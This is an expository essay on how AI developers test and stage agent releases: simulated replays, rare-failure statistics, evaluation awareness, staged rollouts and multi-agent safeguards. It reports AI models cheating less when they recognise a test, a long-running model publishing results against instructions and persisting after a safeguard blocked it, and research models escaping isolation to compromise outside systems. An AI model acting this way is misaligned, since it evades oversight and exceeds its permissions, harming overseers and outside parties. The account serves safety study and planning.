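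OpenAI's solution is to have a second language model simulate the agent's tools. When the agent under test asks to read a file or query a server, this simulator writes the response. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 recorded tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. They gave the simulator the original record of the task, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and responses, and read-only access to network services. If the agent runs a command that needs only the code, the simulator can execute it and return the real result.

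To check the realism, Williams and colleagues showed another model two versions of the end of a task, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. Without the extra materials, this judge mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all of them, it did so 49.5% of the time, almost exactly the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had also used agents to improve the simulator's and the judge's prompts over eight rounds, so the judge was not easy to fool.

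A judge may still overlook differences that would change the agent's behaviour, so OpenAI also compared rates of misbehaviour. When it replayed GPT-5.4's tasks with the same model, the rates were just about within the margin of error of the real ones. It then replayed the tasks with the unreleased GPT-5.5, which misbehaved more in most categories.

These results are encouraging, but the simulator works best when the new model does roughly what the old one did, because it can then copy the recorded responses. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the record is less useful when the new model takes a substantially different path. For example, the old model might have read a configuration file and moved on, while the new one notices a password in it and tries it on another server. The record doesn't show whether the password works, and read-only access won't reveal what would happen if the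 agent changed something on that server. So when the new model combines its tools in a new way, the simulator has to invent the response.

### What the main study left out

The figures for the 20 kinds of misbehaviour come from ChatGPT conversations with users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues excluded conversations from ChatGPT Enterprise, Codex and OpenAI employees, as well as temporary chats and any conversation with an attached file. They also excluded the API, which other companies use to build products on OpenAI's models. A bank that connects a model to its customer records, or a start-up that sells an agent with 50 skills, would normally use the API. The median error of 1.5 therefore applies to a part of OpenAI's traffic that probably contains relatively little composition.

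The simulation also stops after one reply. A single reply from an agent can include many tool calls, and so a harmful sequence of them, but the simulation misses any harm that develops over several exchanges with the user or in a later session. If an agent saves a stranger's instruction to its memory on Monday and obeys it on Thursday, a test that ends with Monday's reply can at best show that something odd was saved. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating more turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates. That may be true for hateful content or false claims, which a grader can recognise in one reply, but it may not be true for harm that takes several replies to develop.

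Past conversations cannot include tools that did not exist at the time. Williams and colleagues list new third-party tools and connectors among the changes that can make old traffic unrepresentative, and they warn against reading their results as evidence that forecasts would stay accurate after a sudden, large change in what a model can do. For a skill published after the model's release, a developer needs another safeguard, such as a check when the user installs it.

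WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 between volunteers and older ChatGPT models, provides some evidence of how fast old traffic loses its value. Outside auditors have no access to OpenAI's private records, so Williams and colleagues tested whether 100,000 WildChat conversations could replace them. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, which is still accurate enough to be useful. With this public data, the method picked the better-behaved of two models 63.9% of the time. In a companion post, OpenAI reported that the predictions got worse mainly where current use has moved furthest from WildChat, especially for technical and agentic misbehaviour. A two- or three-year-old sample is therefore least reliable for agents, whose tools are still changing quickly.

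Using fresh conversations would help with this. Companies that run their own agents could also replay their records, with their tools and skills, before switching to a new model. This would cover some of the combinations that OpenAI's study omits, but not chains that pass through several companies.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

Realism does not help with failures that are too rare to appear in the number of tests a developer can run. If a failure occurs with probability p in each trial, the chance of n independent trials without one is (1 − p)^n, or approximately e^(−pn). This falls to 5% when pn is about 3, so testers need about 3/p trials to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once.

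| Failure rate | Trials for a 95% chance of seeing it | Chance of seeing it in a million trials | Expected failures in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | Almost 100% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 200,000 | 600,000 | 99% | 5,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 10% | 100 |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 1% | 10 |

OpenAI says that its method cannot be expected to measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, the limit of its experiments. It gives the example of a one-in-ten-million failure, which a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss. That failure would occur about four times an hour in a service used a billion times a day.

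Seeing a failure once is also much easier than measuring its rate. Even after seeing it ten times, the margin of error on the rate is roughly 60% either way, and seeing a one-in-ten-million failure ten times would take about 100 million trials.

Combinations can be rare even when their parts are fairly common. Suppose that one session in 10,000 has a particular pair of skills installed, and that one in 10,000 opens a web page with a hidden instruction that exploits them. If the two conditions are independent, they coincide on average once in 100 million sessions. A simulation of a million sessions would contain about 100 sessions with each condition, but only a 1% chance of containing a session with both.

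But independence is often a bad assumption. People who install those skills may be especially likely to visit that kind of page. If one in 100 of them does, the combination occurs once in a million sessions, which is 100 times more often than if the two were independent. An attacker can raise the rate further by advertising the page to users of the skills. The attacker's page may also not exist yet when the developer runs the simulation, in which case a larger sample of past traffic would not help.

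These calculations treat all failures alike, regardless of severity. A one-in-ten-million chance of a rude reply is unimportant, but the same chance that an agent will wipe a hospital's records may be a reason not to release the agent. OpenAI therefore presents deployment simulation as a complement to red-teaming and other targeted tests, which look for rare but severe failures that someone already suspects.

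### Forecasting from the tail

It may be possible to forecast some failures that are too rare to observe. A model's replies are partly random, so a question about how to make chlorine gas might get a refusal 9,999 times out of 10,000 and dangerous instructions once. An ordinary test, which poses the question only once, would almost certainly record a pass. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead measure the probability of a harmful answer to each question, which they call its elicitation probability. This may show that two questions that both pass an ordinary test carry very different risks.

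They next look at the questions with the highest probabilities, and at how these grow as the number of questions increases. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one question in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that it approximately follows a power law:

−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

Here C and k are constants that depend on the model and the behaviour. To estimate them, Jones and colleagues fit a straight line to the ten most dangerous questions in the test, using the logarithm of n and a transformed probability. They then extend the line to the number of questions they expect after release.

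Suppose, for example, that one question in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in 9 million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 3,000. Then −ln Q is about 16 at n = 100 and 8 at n = 1,000, so it halves when n increases tenfold. If this pattern continues, −ln Q will be 4 at 10,000 questions and 2 at 100,000, which correspond to probabilities of about 2% and 14%. A test with 1,000 questions would almost certainly have produced no harmful answer, yet the worst of 100,000 questions is forecast to elicit one about one time in seven.

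Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth in 86% of cases, compared with 72% across all their settings. The method tended to err towards caution, underestimating the risk only 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fits a curve to all the questions instead of just the worst underestimated it 72% of the time. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is quick to compute. A smaller experiment sampled whole answers, and in 75% of cases the forecasts correctly predicted when the worst question would succeed more often than not.

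Jones and colleagues also gave a model 100,000 sets of instructions, such as telling it to act as a health assistant, and forecast how often it would choose to seek power or avoid shutdown. Their forecasts for the worst set of instructions were off by an average of only 5 percentage points. But the model was answering multiple-choice questions, and they caution that its answers might not match what it does in more open-ended situations.

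The method has two important limits. Jones and colleagues checked it only for deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test. They expect it to extend to billions of queries, but generating that many would be too expensive. They also assume that queries after release come from the same source as the test queries, which rules out attackers who adapt to the model and users who find new uses for it.

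This second assumption is less likely to hold when agents combine skills. If a test leaves out one of those skills, the measured probabilities don't reflect the risks that depend on it, so there is nothing to extrapolate from. If the test includes all the skills, the method could in principle work for agents, because the probability that an agent leaks a file, say one run in 10,000, is an elicitation probability like any other. Measuring it would be expensive, since each sample is a whole task with perhaps hundreds of tool calls.

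Williams and colleagues suggest that future deployment simulations could look for rare failures by deliberately including more of the situations in which failures are likely, then correcting for the bias. They cite Jones and colleagues and newer work, including *Estimating tail risks in language model output distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026). Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 involves an agent with access to both email and a command line, and that one in 10,000 of those goes badly wrong. The overall failure rate is one in ten million, and finding a failure would take 30 million random trials. If testers replay only conversations with such agents, 30,000 trials are enough. This reduction depends on testers correctly guessing which conversations are risky, and Williams and colleagues note that the method won't help if old conversations don't trigger the new behaviour.

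### Models that recognise a test

The main objection to better testing is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. More trials would not correct for this, because they would all measure the wrong behaviour. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model capable of both deception and evaluation awareness could appear harmless in tests and act differently after release.

In at least some tests, models now consider whether they are being evaluated most of the time. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic's 43% figure for Mythos 5.2 is narrower because it counts only cases in which this awareness affected a substantive choice.

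A model might recognise every test and still not change its behaviour. There is less evidence on how much behaviour changes, and it is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line lowered the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls this result, which came from a few days' work on one task, very tentative, but it fits the pattern that Apollo Research fears.

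In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, a study at OpenAI, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, both in tests and in comparable real situations. All six did worse in the tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often misstated the test's purpose. For instance, an agent that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might ignore a warning it would follow in ordinary work.

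Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the agent. Saying only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose or a wrong one shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions. This may also explain peralice's result, because Fable 5.2 learned from the added line that its behaviour was being tested. If so, developers can't reliably judge how far the results are off from the share of runs in which a model suspects a test, and would also need to know what the model thinks the test is about.

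Developers can deal with evaluation awareness in two ways. One is to train models to behave the same whether or not they suspect a test, which cheema calls evaluation invariance and which Anthropic encourages in the document that sets out Claude's intended character. The other is to make tests that models cannot tell from real use, which is where deployment simulation has its best results. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to identify the evaluations in a mixture of real conversations, simulated ones and conventional tests. It labelled 5.4% of the real conversations and 5.1% of the simulated ones as evaluations, compared with 99% to 100% of the conventional tests.

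The model's written reasoning showed a similar pattern. The model mentioned being in an alignment test in 26.8% of runs in a set of tests for scheming, but in only 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones. Replayed traffic looks real to the model because everything except the final reply is real.

These figures answer the objection for ordinary chats with GPT-5.2, but it is less clear that they do so for newer models. GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations it had started itself. In an actual forecast, the new model continues a conversation in which another model wrote the earlier replies, and a sufficiently perceptive model might detect that it would not have written them. Mythos 5.2 seems more likely to detect this than GPT-5.2, but nobody has published equivalent figures for it.

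More fundamentally, testers cannot give an unreleased model a real opportunity to do serious harm. They can replay a million requests for recipes and bug fixes with complete realism, but to test whether the model would steal a company's credentials, they have to fake the credentials, the company or both. A model that misbehaves only when it can do real harm could pass every ordinary replay and might recognize the fakes. The GPT-5 results show no sign of such a model, but a test built from ordinary conversations would be unlikely to find one.

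Apollo Research proposes giving outside evaluators access to the model's internal states, which may show signs of evaluation awareness even if the model never mentions it. Evaluators can also alter those states during a test to see whether the behaviour changes. This access would help with grading too. For misbehaviour that involves deception, Williams and colleagues use graders that read the model's written reasoning, but warn that future models may leave out important steps or hide their intentions. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

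### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

Tests before release sometimes lead a company to withhold a model. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters quoted the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks that users had authorised. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

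Tests found that GPT-6.1 Astra did not stay within authorised tasks. This is some evidence against the most pessimistic view of evaluation awareness, because whatever the model recognised about its tests, it did not hide enough of its behaviour to pass them. The failure also matters for how agents combine capabilities, since an agent that ignores the limits of its task is more likely to use its tools together in ways nobody intended. But one success is weak evidence of how often tests miss problems, because a model that passes by mistake looks the same as a safe one at release.

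After incidents with a model designed for long tasks, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and turned the failures into adversarial evaluations. It found that models that did better on these evaluations also behaved more safely in real use. This is good evidence that developers can make tests more realistic, although in this case OpenAI learned what to test only from failures in limited internal use.

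## The view that release should go in stages

OpenAI could build those tests only because some of its staff had already used the model and seen it fail. Supporters of staged release expect developers to keep finding failures through use, since no set of tests will cover everything an agent does in real work. They would give a new agent to a few users, watch it, and widen access only as the evidence improves. A failure that the tests missed then affects a few people instead of millions, and the developer can still withdraw the agent.

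### From GPT-2 to hosted agents

OpenAI made staged release well known with GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs. In February 2019 the company published only the smallest of four versions because it feared people would use the larger ones for spam and fake news. Larger versions followed in May and August. OpenAI published the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. By then, two computer scientists from Brown University had trained and published their own copy, using about $50,000 worth of computing.

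OpenAI could not reverse the stages of GPT-2's release, because anyone who had downloaded a version could keep it. This is still true of models whose weights are public. But most frontier models now run on servers that the developer controls, so the developer can limit who uses them, change the safeguards or withdraw the model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared early company policies and found that they called for tests during training, before deployment and after it. The policies also set conditions for halting if the safeguards proved insufficient.

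### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an unusually detailed account of one such halt. The model was built to work alone for very long periods and had recently disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI allowed limited, monitored use inside the company.

The model then misbehaved in ways the existing tests had missed. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case OpenAI had told it to post its results only on the company's internal chat, but the task's instructions, which came from an outside project, asked for results on a public website, and the model published them there. In another, it tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted to the same problem, and it kept trying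 after a safeguard blocked it. OpenAI notes that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even though nobody would approve the outcome.

OpenAI paused access and built new tests from these incidents. It had found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long tasks. It trained this model to remember them, and the model stayed within its instructions for longer. A new monitor reads the whole trajectory instead of judging one action at a time. It can pause a session and alert the user, who may resume the work after a false alarm. OpenAI also gave users a clearer view of what the model had done.

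Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention.

This is good evidence that limited use can reveal failures that tests miss, but the evidence that the repairs worked is weaker. OpenAI gives no counts for the replay and warns that the model might not repeat the same actions, partly because the reconstructed environments were imperfect. One of the "low-severity" misses was a command to end every process the model was allowed to stop on a machine. It was partly luck that the command timed out before it ran.

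The pause also came too late to contain the results that the model had published. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants in the project had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. One of those entries came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was evaluating on the same task. Nobody was hurt, and the method was useful, but results published during limited internal use at one company had reached another company's agent, and ending the session could not reverse that.

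### What each stage requires

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides the handling of a model into stages of research, use by staff and public release. A model moves to the next stage only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards, according to a Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

| Stage | What the model can reach | What OpenAI requires |
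|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated machines without internet access | Several layers of isolation, which OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to break; monitoring of all frontier models |
| Staff use | The internet, internal chat, source code and company systems | Tests of alignment and of how easily people can monitor the model; replays of past coding tasks; filters against cyber and biological misuse |
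| Public release | A much wider range of users, tasks and environments | Further safety tests, automated attacks, a system card and a review of alerts from staff use; outside testing for the most capable models |

OpenAI changes its safeguards from stage to stage because the risks change. During research, it considers alignment too unreliable to prevent harm by itself, so it depends mainly on isolation and monitoring. But staff can't do much real work with an isolated model. When OpenAI takes the model out of isolation so they can use it, which it calls a large change in risk, it has to rely more on how the model behaves.

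OpenAI also needs to be able to stop a model quickly. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a research job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains that the monitoring system sends Control Room the job's number. The next time the job asks for model output, the servers check whether it still has permission and refuse if it doesn't. The delay occurs because the servers briefly store earlier permissions. If Control Room fails, the servers refuse all requests from frontier research jobs. Public services have separate shutdown arrangements.

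Those 35 seconds begin only after a person decides to stop the job or an automatic monitor triggers the stop. In September 2026 a model in training gained limited access to the internet. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but 日本時事新聞 reports that the job ran for two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. Automatic stopping would have shortened that time, while a faster switch would have made almost no difference. The November rules require automatic stopping whenever the monitor detects that a model has reached the internet. Cutting off a model's output also doesn't undo its earlier actions, and a program it has already started may continue to run.

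### Safety cases as gates

A review between stages needs a standard for what counts as enough evidence. One candidate is the safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. To turn a list of test scores into a safety case, someone must explain why those scores indicate that harm is unlikely where people will use the system.

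For the agent that files expenses, the main claim might be that it will not send receipts outside the company. The developer could argue that the agent can connect only to the expense server, and support this with the network settings and a record of failed attempts to connect elsewhere. If a customer installs an email skill, that argument no longer holds, even if every test result is still correct, and the developer has to make a new case for the agent with the email skill.

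Safety cases suit staged release well because each wider release changes the context, and the developer must say which parts of the old argument still apply. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) extends the idea to training, proposing that developers should need structured safety documentation to continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. But it calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. For now, a safety case is probably more useful for exposing a missing argument than for proving that a release is safe.

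### How Anthropic and Google DeepMind limit access

OpenAI bases its stages on how far a model has moved out of the laboratory. Anthropic also divides access by type of user, as with Fable and the less restricted Mythos. Some users may therefore never reach the next stage, and Anthropic can keep Mythos from the public indefinitely. OpenAI has similar programmes that give certain capabilities only to vetted security specialists and life scientists.

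Anthropic has also released an agent to successively larger groups. In August 2025 it began a pilot of Claude for Chrome, which works in the user's web browser, with 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan. Its announcement, *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, explained that internal testing could not reproduce the full complexity of how people browse. It also reported that prompt injection succeeded in 23.6% of test attacks without the new defences and 11.2% with them. Anthropic therefore knew that some attacks could still work when the pilot began, and the small number of users was one of the safeguards. It later opened the extension to all paying subscribers.

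Google DeepMind gave a small group of trusted testers access to its browser agent, Project Mariner, in December 2024. The agent could act only in the browser tab the user had open, and it had to ask before sensitive actions such as a purchase. In May 2025 Google made it available to American subscribers to its most expensive plan. The September 2025 version of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework* requires a safety case review before a model that has reached a critical capability level is launched externally. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, it also requires these reviews for large-scale internal use.

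Insiders make most of these decisions at other labs, as they do at OpenAI. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* lists who was responsible under the labs' 2025 policies. At Google DeepMind, internal councils approved the response when a model reached an alert threshold. Anthropic referred high-risk cases to its board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors.

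### How a company can stage its own agent

Most companies that use agents don't train models, but they can build agents on existing models and release those agents in stages. Software companies have long released new versions of websites and apps this way.

A company can begin offline, by giving the new agent past requests and grading its answers. It can then move the agent to a sandbox, a copy of the working environment with invented customers and accounts, where the agent can complete whole tasks without affecting anything real. In shadow running, the new agent receives copies of live requests while the old one continues to serve customers. The system records what the new agent would do but does not carry it out.

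For agents, shadow running has the same weakness as replaying old tasks. If the new agent tries to cancel a flight, the airline's system never receives the request, so the company running the test has to invent the reply. The test is therefore most realistic up to the agent's first action that changes something.

After that, the company sends a small share of its traffic to the new agent and increases the share in steps. At each step it needs a way to roll back to the previous version. This involves restoring the old instructions, skills, tools and permissions along with the old model. The company also has to deal with whatever the new version saved to memory, or the old agent may act on the new one's mistakes. It can't recall an email and may not be able to recover a payment, but it can delay such actions during the early stages, for example by holding every refund for a day to leave time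 to cancel.

### A rollout with numbers

In a hypothetical example, a travel company's agent handles 100,000 customer requests a day. The company wants to introduce a version that can read customers' emails and issue refunds. Sending one customer's data to another would be a serious failure, and refunding the wrong amount would be a minor one. The old process gets a refund wrong in 20 of every 10,000 requests.

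In the table, "would probably reveal" means that a stage has a 95% chance of producing at least one example of the failure, by the earlier arithmetic.

| Stage | Requests | Rarest failure it would probably reveal | The company stops if it finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | One data leak, or clearly more errors than before |
| Sandbox | 6,000 | 1 in 2,000 | One data leak |
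| Shadow running | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000, up to the first real action | One proposal to send data to the wrong person |
| 1% of traffic, 15 days | 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 | One data leak or 42 wrong refunds |
| 10% of traffic, 15 days | 150,000 | 1 in 50,000 | One data leak or 335 wrong refunds |
| 50% of traffic, 12 days | 600,000 | 1 in 200,000 | One data leak or 1,270 wrong refunds |
| All traffic, first 30 days | 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | One data leak, or wrong refunds well above the old rate |

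The refund limits allow for chance. If the new version is exactly as accurate as the old process, the company should expect 30 wrong refunds in the 1% stage, and the count will reach the limit of 42 only about 2% of the time. If the new version makes twice as many errors, the count will reach 42 more than 99% of the time. The 1% stage would catch a 20% increase in errors less than one time in five, while the 10% stage would catch it about nine times in ten.

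Suppose that the new version leaks a customer's data once in 20,000 requests. The offline tests and the sandbox would probably miss this, and the 1% stage has only about a 50% chance of producing a leak. The 10% stage would produce one every two days. If the company takes a week to notice the first leak, three or four more will occur in that time, compared with about 35 more if it had released the new version to everyone at once. So staging prevents most of the damage here, even though the failure gets past several of the stages.

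All of this assumes that somebody recognises a leak when it happens and that early requests resemble later ones. The second assumption is plausible for refunds if the company chooses customers at random, but not if it starts with volunteers.

### Internal use is already a deployment

The first stage, when the model is still inside the company, may be less safe than it looks. An agent used only by staff may have access to source code and internal systems that no customer's agent could reach. It can also affect people outside the company, as the long-running model showed.

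An incident in July 2026 shows that even testing can cause outside harm. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that models with reduced safeguards escaped isolation during internal cybersecurity tests. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. 日本時事新聞 adds that the agent mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. Safeguards that begin with a decision to release would not have applied to it.

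Company policies have only partly caught up with this. The risk process in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers externally deployed models, but it covers internal deployment only in some cases, for risks from circumventing oversight. OpenAI has responded by adding controls to the earlier stages. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. Since that summer, the company has required stronger isolation for research jobs that run untrusted code and has extended its monitoring to many more jobs.

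These changes answer much of the objection, but they also change what staged release means. If research can harm outsiders, every stage puts them at some risk, so a company needs some evidence of safety before its first serious test.

### Pressure to shorten the stages

The travel company's three partial stages take 42 days. If a competitor is about to launch a similar agent, the company might cut each stage to three days and finish in nine. It could then reliably find only failures that occur at least once in 1,000 requests during the 1% stage, and at least once in 50,000 during the 50% stage. The company would finish nearly five weeks sooner, and nobody would see the drawback unless a rare failure happened later.

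AI developers face the same choice with more at stake. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run remained on hold. It said the new security work was causing "great cost and delays" to research. The expanded monitoring alone uses about a fifth as much computing as the work it covers. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* quotes a spokesperson as saying that customers will not pay for the monitoring. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* expresses doubt that such restraint will last under commercial pressure.

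OpenAI has stopped more than once. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October, after the model in training reached the internet, and it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in the same month. These costly decisions count against the view that the stages are only for show. However, each followed an incident or a failed test. They don't show that a company would stay at a stage long enough to find a rare failure when nothing has gone wrong and a competitor is ahead.

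OpenAI argues that a company that holds back alone can lose ground, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary. It wants developers to agree on thresholds and to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one. It also wants governments to change the incentives and help with monitoring. Such an agreement could keep competition from shortening the stages if enough developers joined and outsiders could check that they complied. It would have little effect on the thousands of companies that build agents on these models and set their own timetables.

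### Combinations that a small release does not contain

Early users are few, and they often differ from later ones. Employees know the system well and rarely try to abuse it, and subscribers to an expensive plan are likely to be enthusiasts. Attackers have little reason to set a trap for an agent that only 1,000 people use. OpenAI expects deliberate misuse to become a larger problem at public release, when it adds investigations that can link suspicious activity across accounts.

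A small release is especially unlikely to reveal failures that occur only when several agents interact. Suppose that 10,000 of the travel company's daily requests involve both a refund agent and a booking agent, and that one in 500 of these requests causes harm when both agents are new versions. If the company independently assigns 1% of each kind of agent to the new version, both will be new in only one request in 10,000, or one a day. Over the whole stage there would be 15 such requests, which gives the company a 3% chance of seeing the failure. After full release, the failure would happen 20 times a day.

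If a share *s* of agents is new and a failure needs *k* new agents together, the failure can occur in a share *s* to the power *k* of the requests that use *k* agents. In the 10% stage, that is one in every 100 requests that use two agents and one in every 1,000 that use three. This stage would produce about three of the two-agent failures, enough for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Failures that need more agents tend to appear later, when more customers are exposed.

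If the company controls all the agents, it can fix this fairly simply by assigning whole requests to the new version, so that every agent working on a request is new. Even the 1% stage then contains 1,500 requests with two new agents. Developers can also create large groups deliberately. OpenAI combined 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI gives such work as a reason for strict controls during research. OpenAI's early stages therefore sometimes contain more agents than most customers will ever use together, though these agents all work for the same company on one task.

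Outside tools and agents are harder to include in a staged release. The travel company can't decide when an airline updates its own agent or when a stranger publishes a new skill. It could treat every new connection as a release and start again at 1%. But if it adds one skill a week and each rollout takes six weeks, about six rollouts will always be in progress, and the combination being tested in each will change before that rollout ends. It could instead allow only approved tools and add new ones slowly. The evidence from each stage would then stay valid for longer, but the company would lose some of the usefulness of connecting agents freely.

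## The view that risk arises among agents and must be governed there

The travel company can decide how quickly to release its own refund agent, but its customers may soon send agents to ask for refunds. The company didn't build those agents, can't test them and may not know they are there. On the fourth view, we should plan for this situation and focus on making the network in which agents meet safe. Spera's theorem concerns what agents can reach when they pool their capabilities, but on this view agents can also change how other agents behave, even if none of them gains a new capability.

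### General ability in a group of narrower agents

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, presents the most ambitious version of this view. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can perform any task humans routinely perform. Most safety research assumes that a single developer will build such a system and can test it before release. The paper instead proposes the "patchwork AGI hypothesis", that this level of ability may first appear in a group of agents, none of which has it alone.

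Their example is a financial analysis report. Agent A plans the work and assigns the tasks. Agent B searches for market news and company filings, agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings, and agent D runs code to analyse the trends. Agent A then combines the results into a summary. None of the four can produce the analysis alone, so a developer who tested each one separately would not find this ability.

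The argument for expecting such groups is mainly economic. A frontier model costs more than most tasks justify, so businesses will often prefer cheaper specialists, plus software that sends each task to the right one. Shared protocols such as the Model Context Protocol make specialists easier to connect. If connecting them stays expensive, the network will remain sparse and general ability will arrive later, but if it becomes almost free, the network could grow faster than anyone can build safeguards for it. The group's ability could also jump suddenly, without any specialist improving, if someone introduced a planning agent that divided work among them more skilfully.

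A group of agents could develop abilities that its members lack without anyone noticing, because no developer would be testing the group as a whole. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve, across a wide range of fields. Overseers could track the hardest tasks the best groups complete, how often new collaborations produce new abilities, and which agents communicate with which. A stable cluster that exchanges large amounts of information might be turning into what the researchers call an "intelligence core". They expect that group abilities may grow continuously, in which case the trend would be more informative than any single threshold.

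The evidence for the hypothesis is mixed. OpenAI's 10,000 agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which shows how much a large group can achieve. But OpenAI assembled that group deliberately, and the hypothesis is mainly about specialists that find each other without anyone planning it. Single agents have also improved a great deal. Tomašev and colleagues supported their hypothesis partly by noting that most models could not manage software tasks that take a person three hours, but the best agents now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The more general a single agent becomes, the less likely it is that a group of narrow ones will reach general intelligence first. However, the case for governing the network doesn't depend on which comes first, because agents can collude or fail to coordinate at much lower levels of ability.

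### Four layers of defence

Tomašev and colleagues propose to put agents in a controlled marketplace, where they buy and sell services under rules that people have designed. They divide the safeguards into four layers:

| Layer | Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Set the rules under which agents deal with each other | Controlled connections to the outside world, identities tied to a legal owner, automatic halts |
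| Safety of each agent | Set a minimum standard for entering the market | Resistance to attack, reliable shutdown, a separate sandbox for each agent |
| Monitoring and oversight | Detect failures that nobody anticipated | Risk indicators, maps of interactions, continuous red-teaming, tools for investigating incidents |
| Regulation | Provide authority from outside the market | Liability, insurance, limits on concentrated power, international standards |

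The first layer would require an agent to deposit a bond before taking on a high-stakes task. The agent would lose the bond if an independent overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. Agents would also pay fees for harm they cause others. For example, an agent that filled a shared database with near-duplicates would make everyone's searches slower and less accurate, so it would pay a high fee for data that was 95% redundant and a low fee for new data. Circuit breakers, an idea from stock exchanges, would slow or pause the market if activity suddenly surged. Firewalls would separate kinds of work, so that an agent that runs code could reach one with access to private data only through a monitored gateway.

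The other layers also look different when they apply to a group of agents. To stop an agent reliably, for instance, overseers must also stop all the work it has delegated to others. Monitors should keep some of their thresholds secret, because agents might otherwise learn to stay just below them.

Tomašev and colleagues expect no single layer to be enough, so they rely on four layers failing for different reasons. If each layer independently missed one dangerous event in ten, together they would miss only one in 10,000. But if the agents, the monitors and the overseer that decides about bonds all ran on the same model, one well-crafted deception might get past them all, and the real figure could be much closer to one in ten. The marketplace also needs some central infrastructure, and anyone who took control of it could switch the safeguards off.

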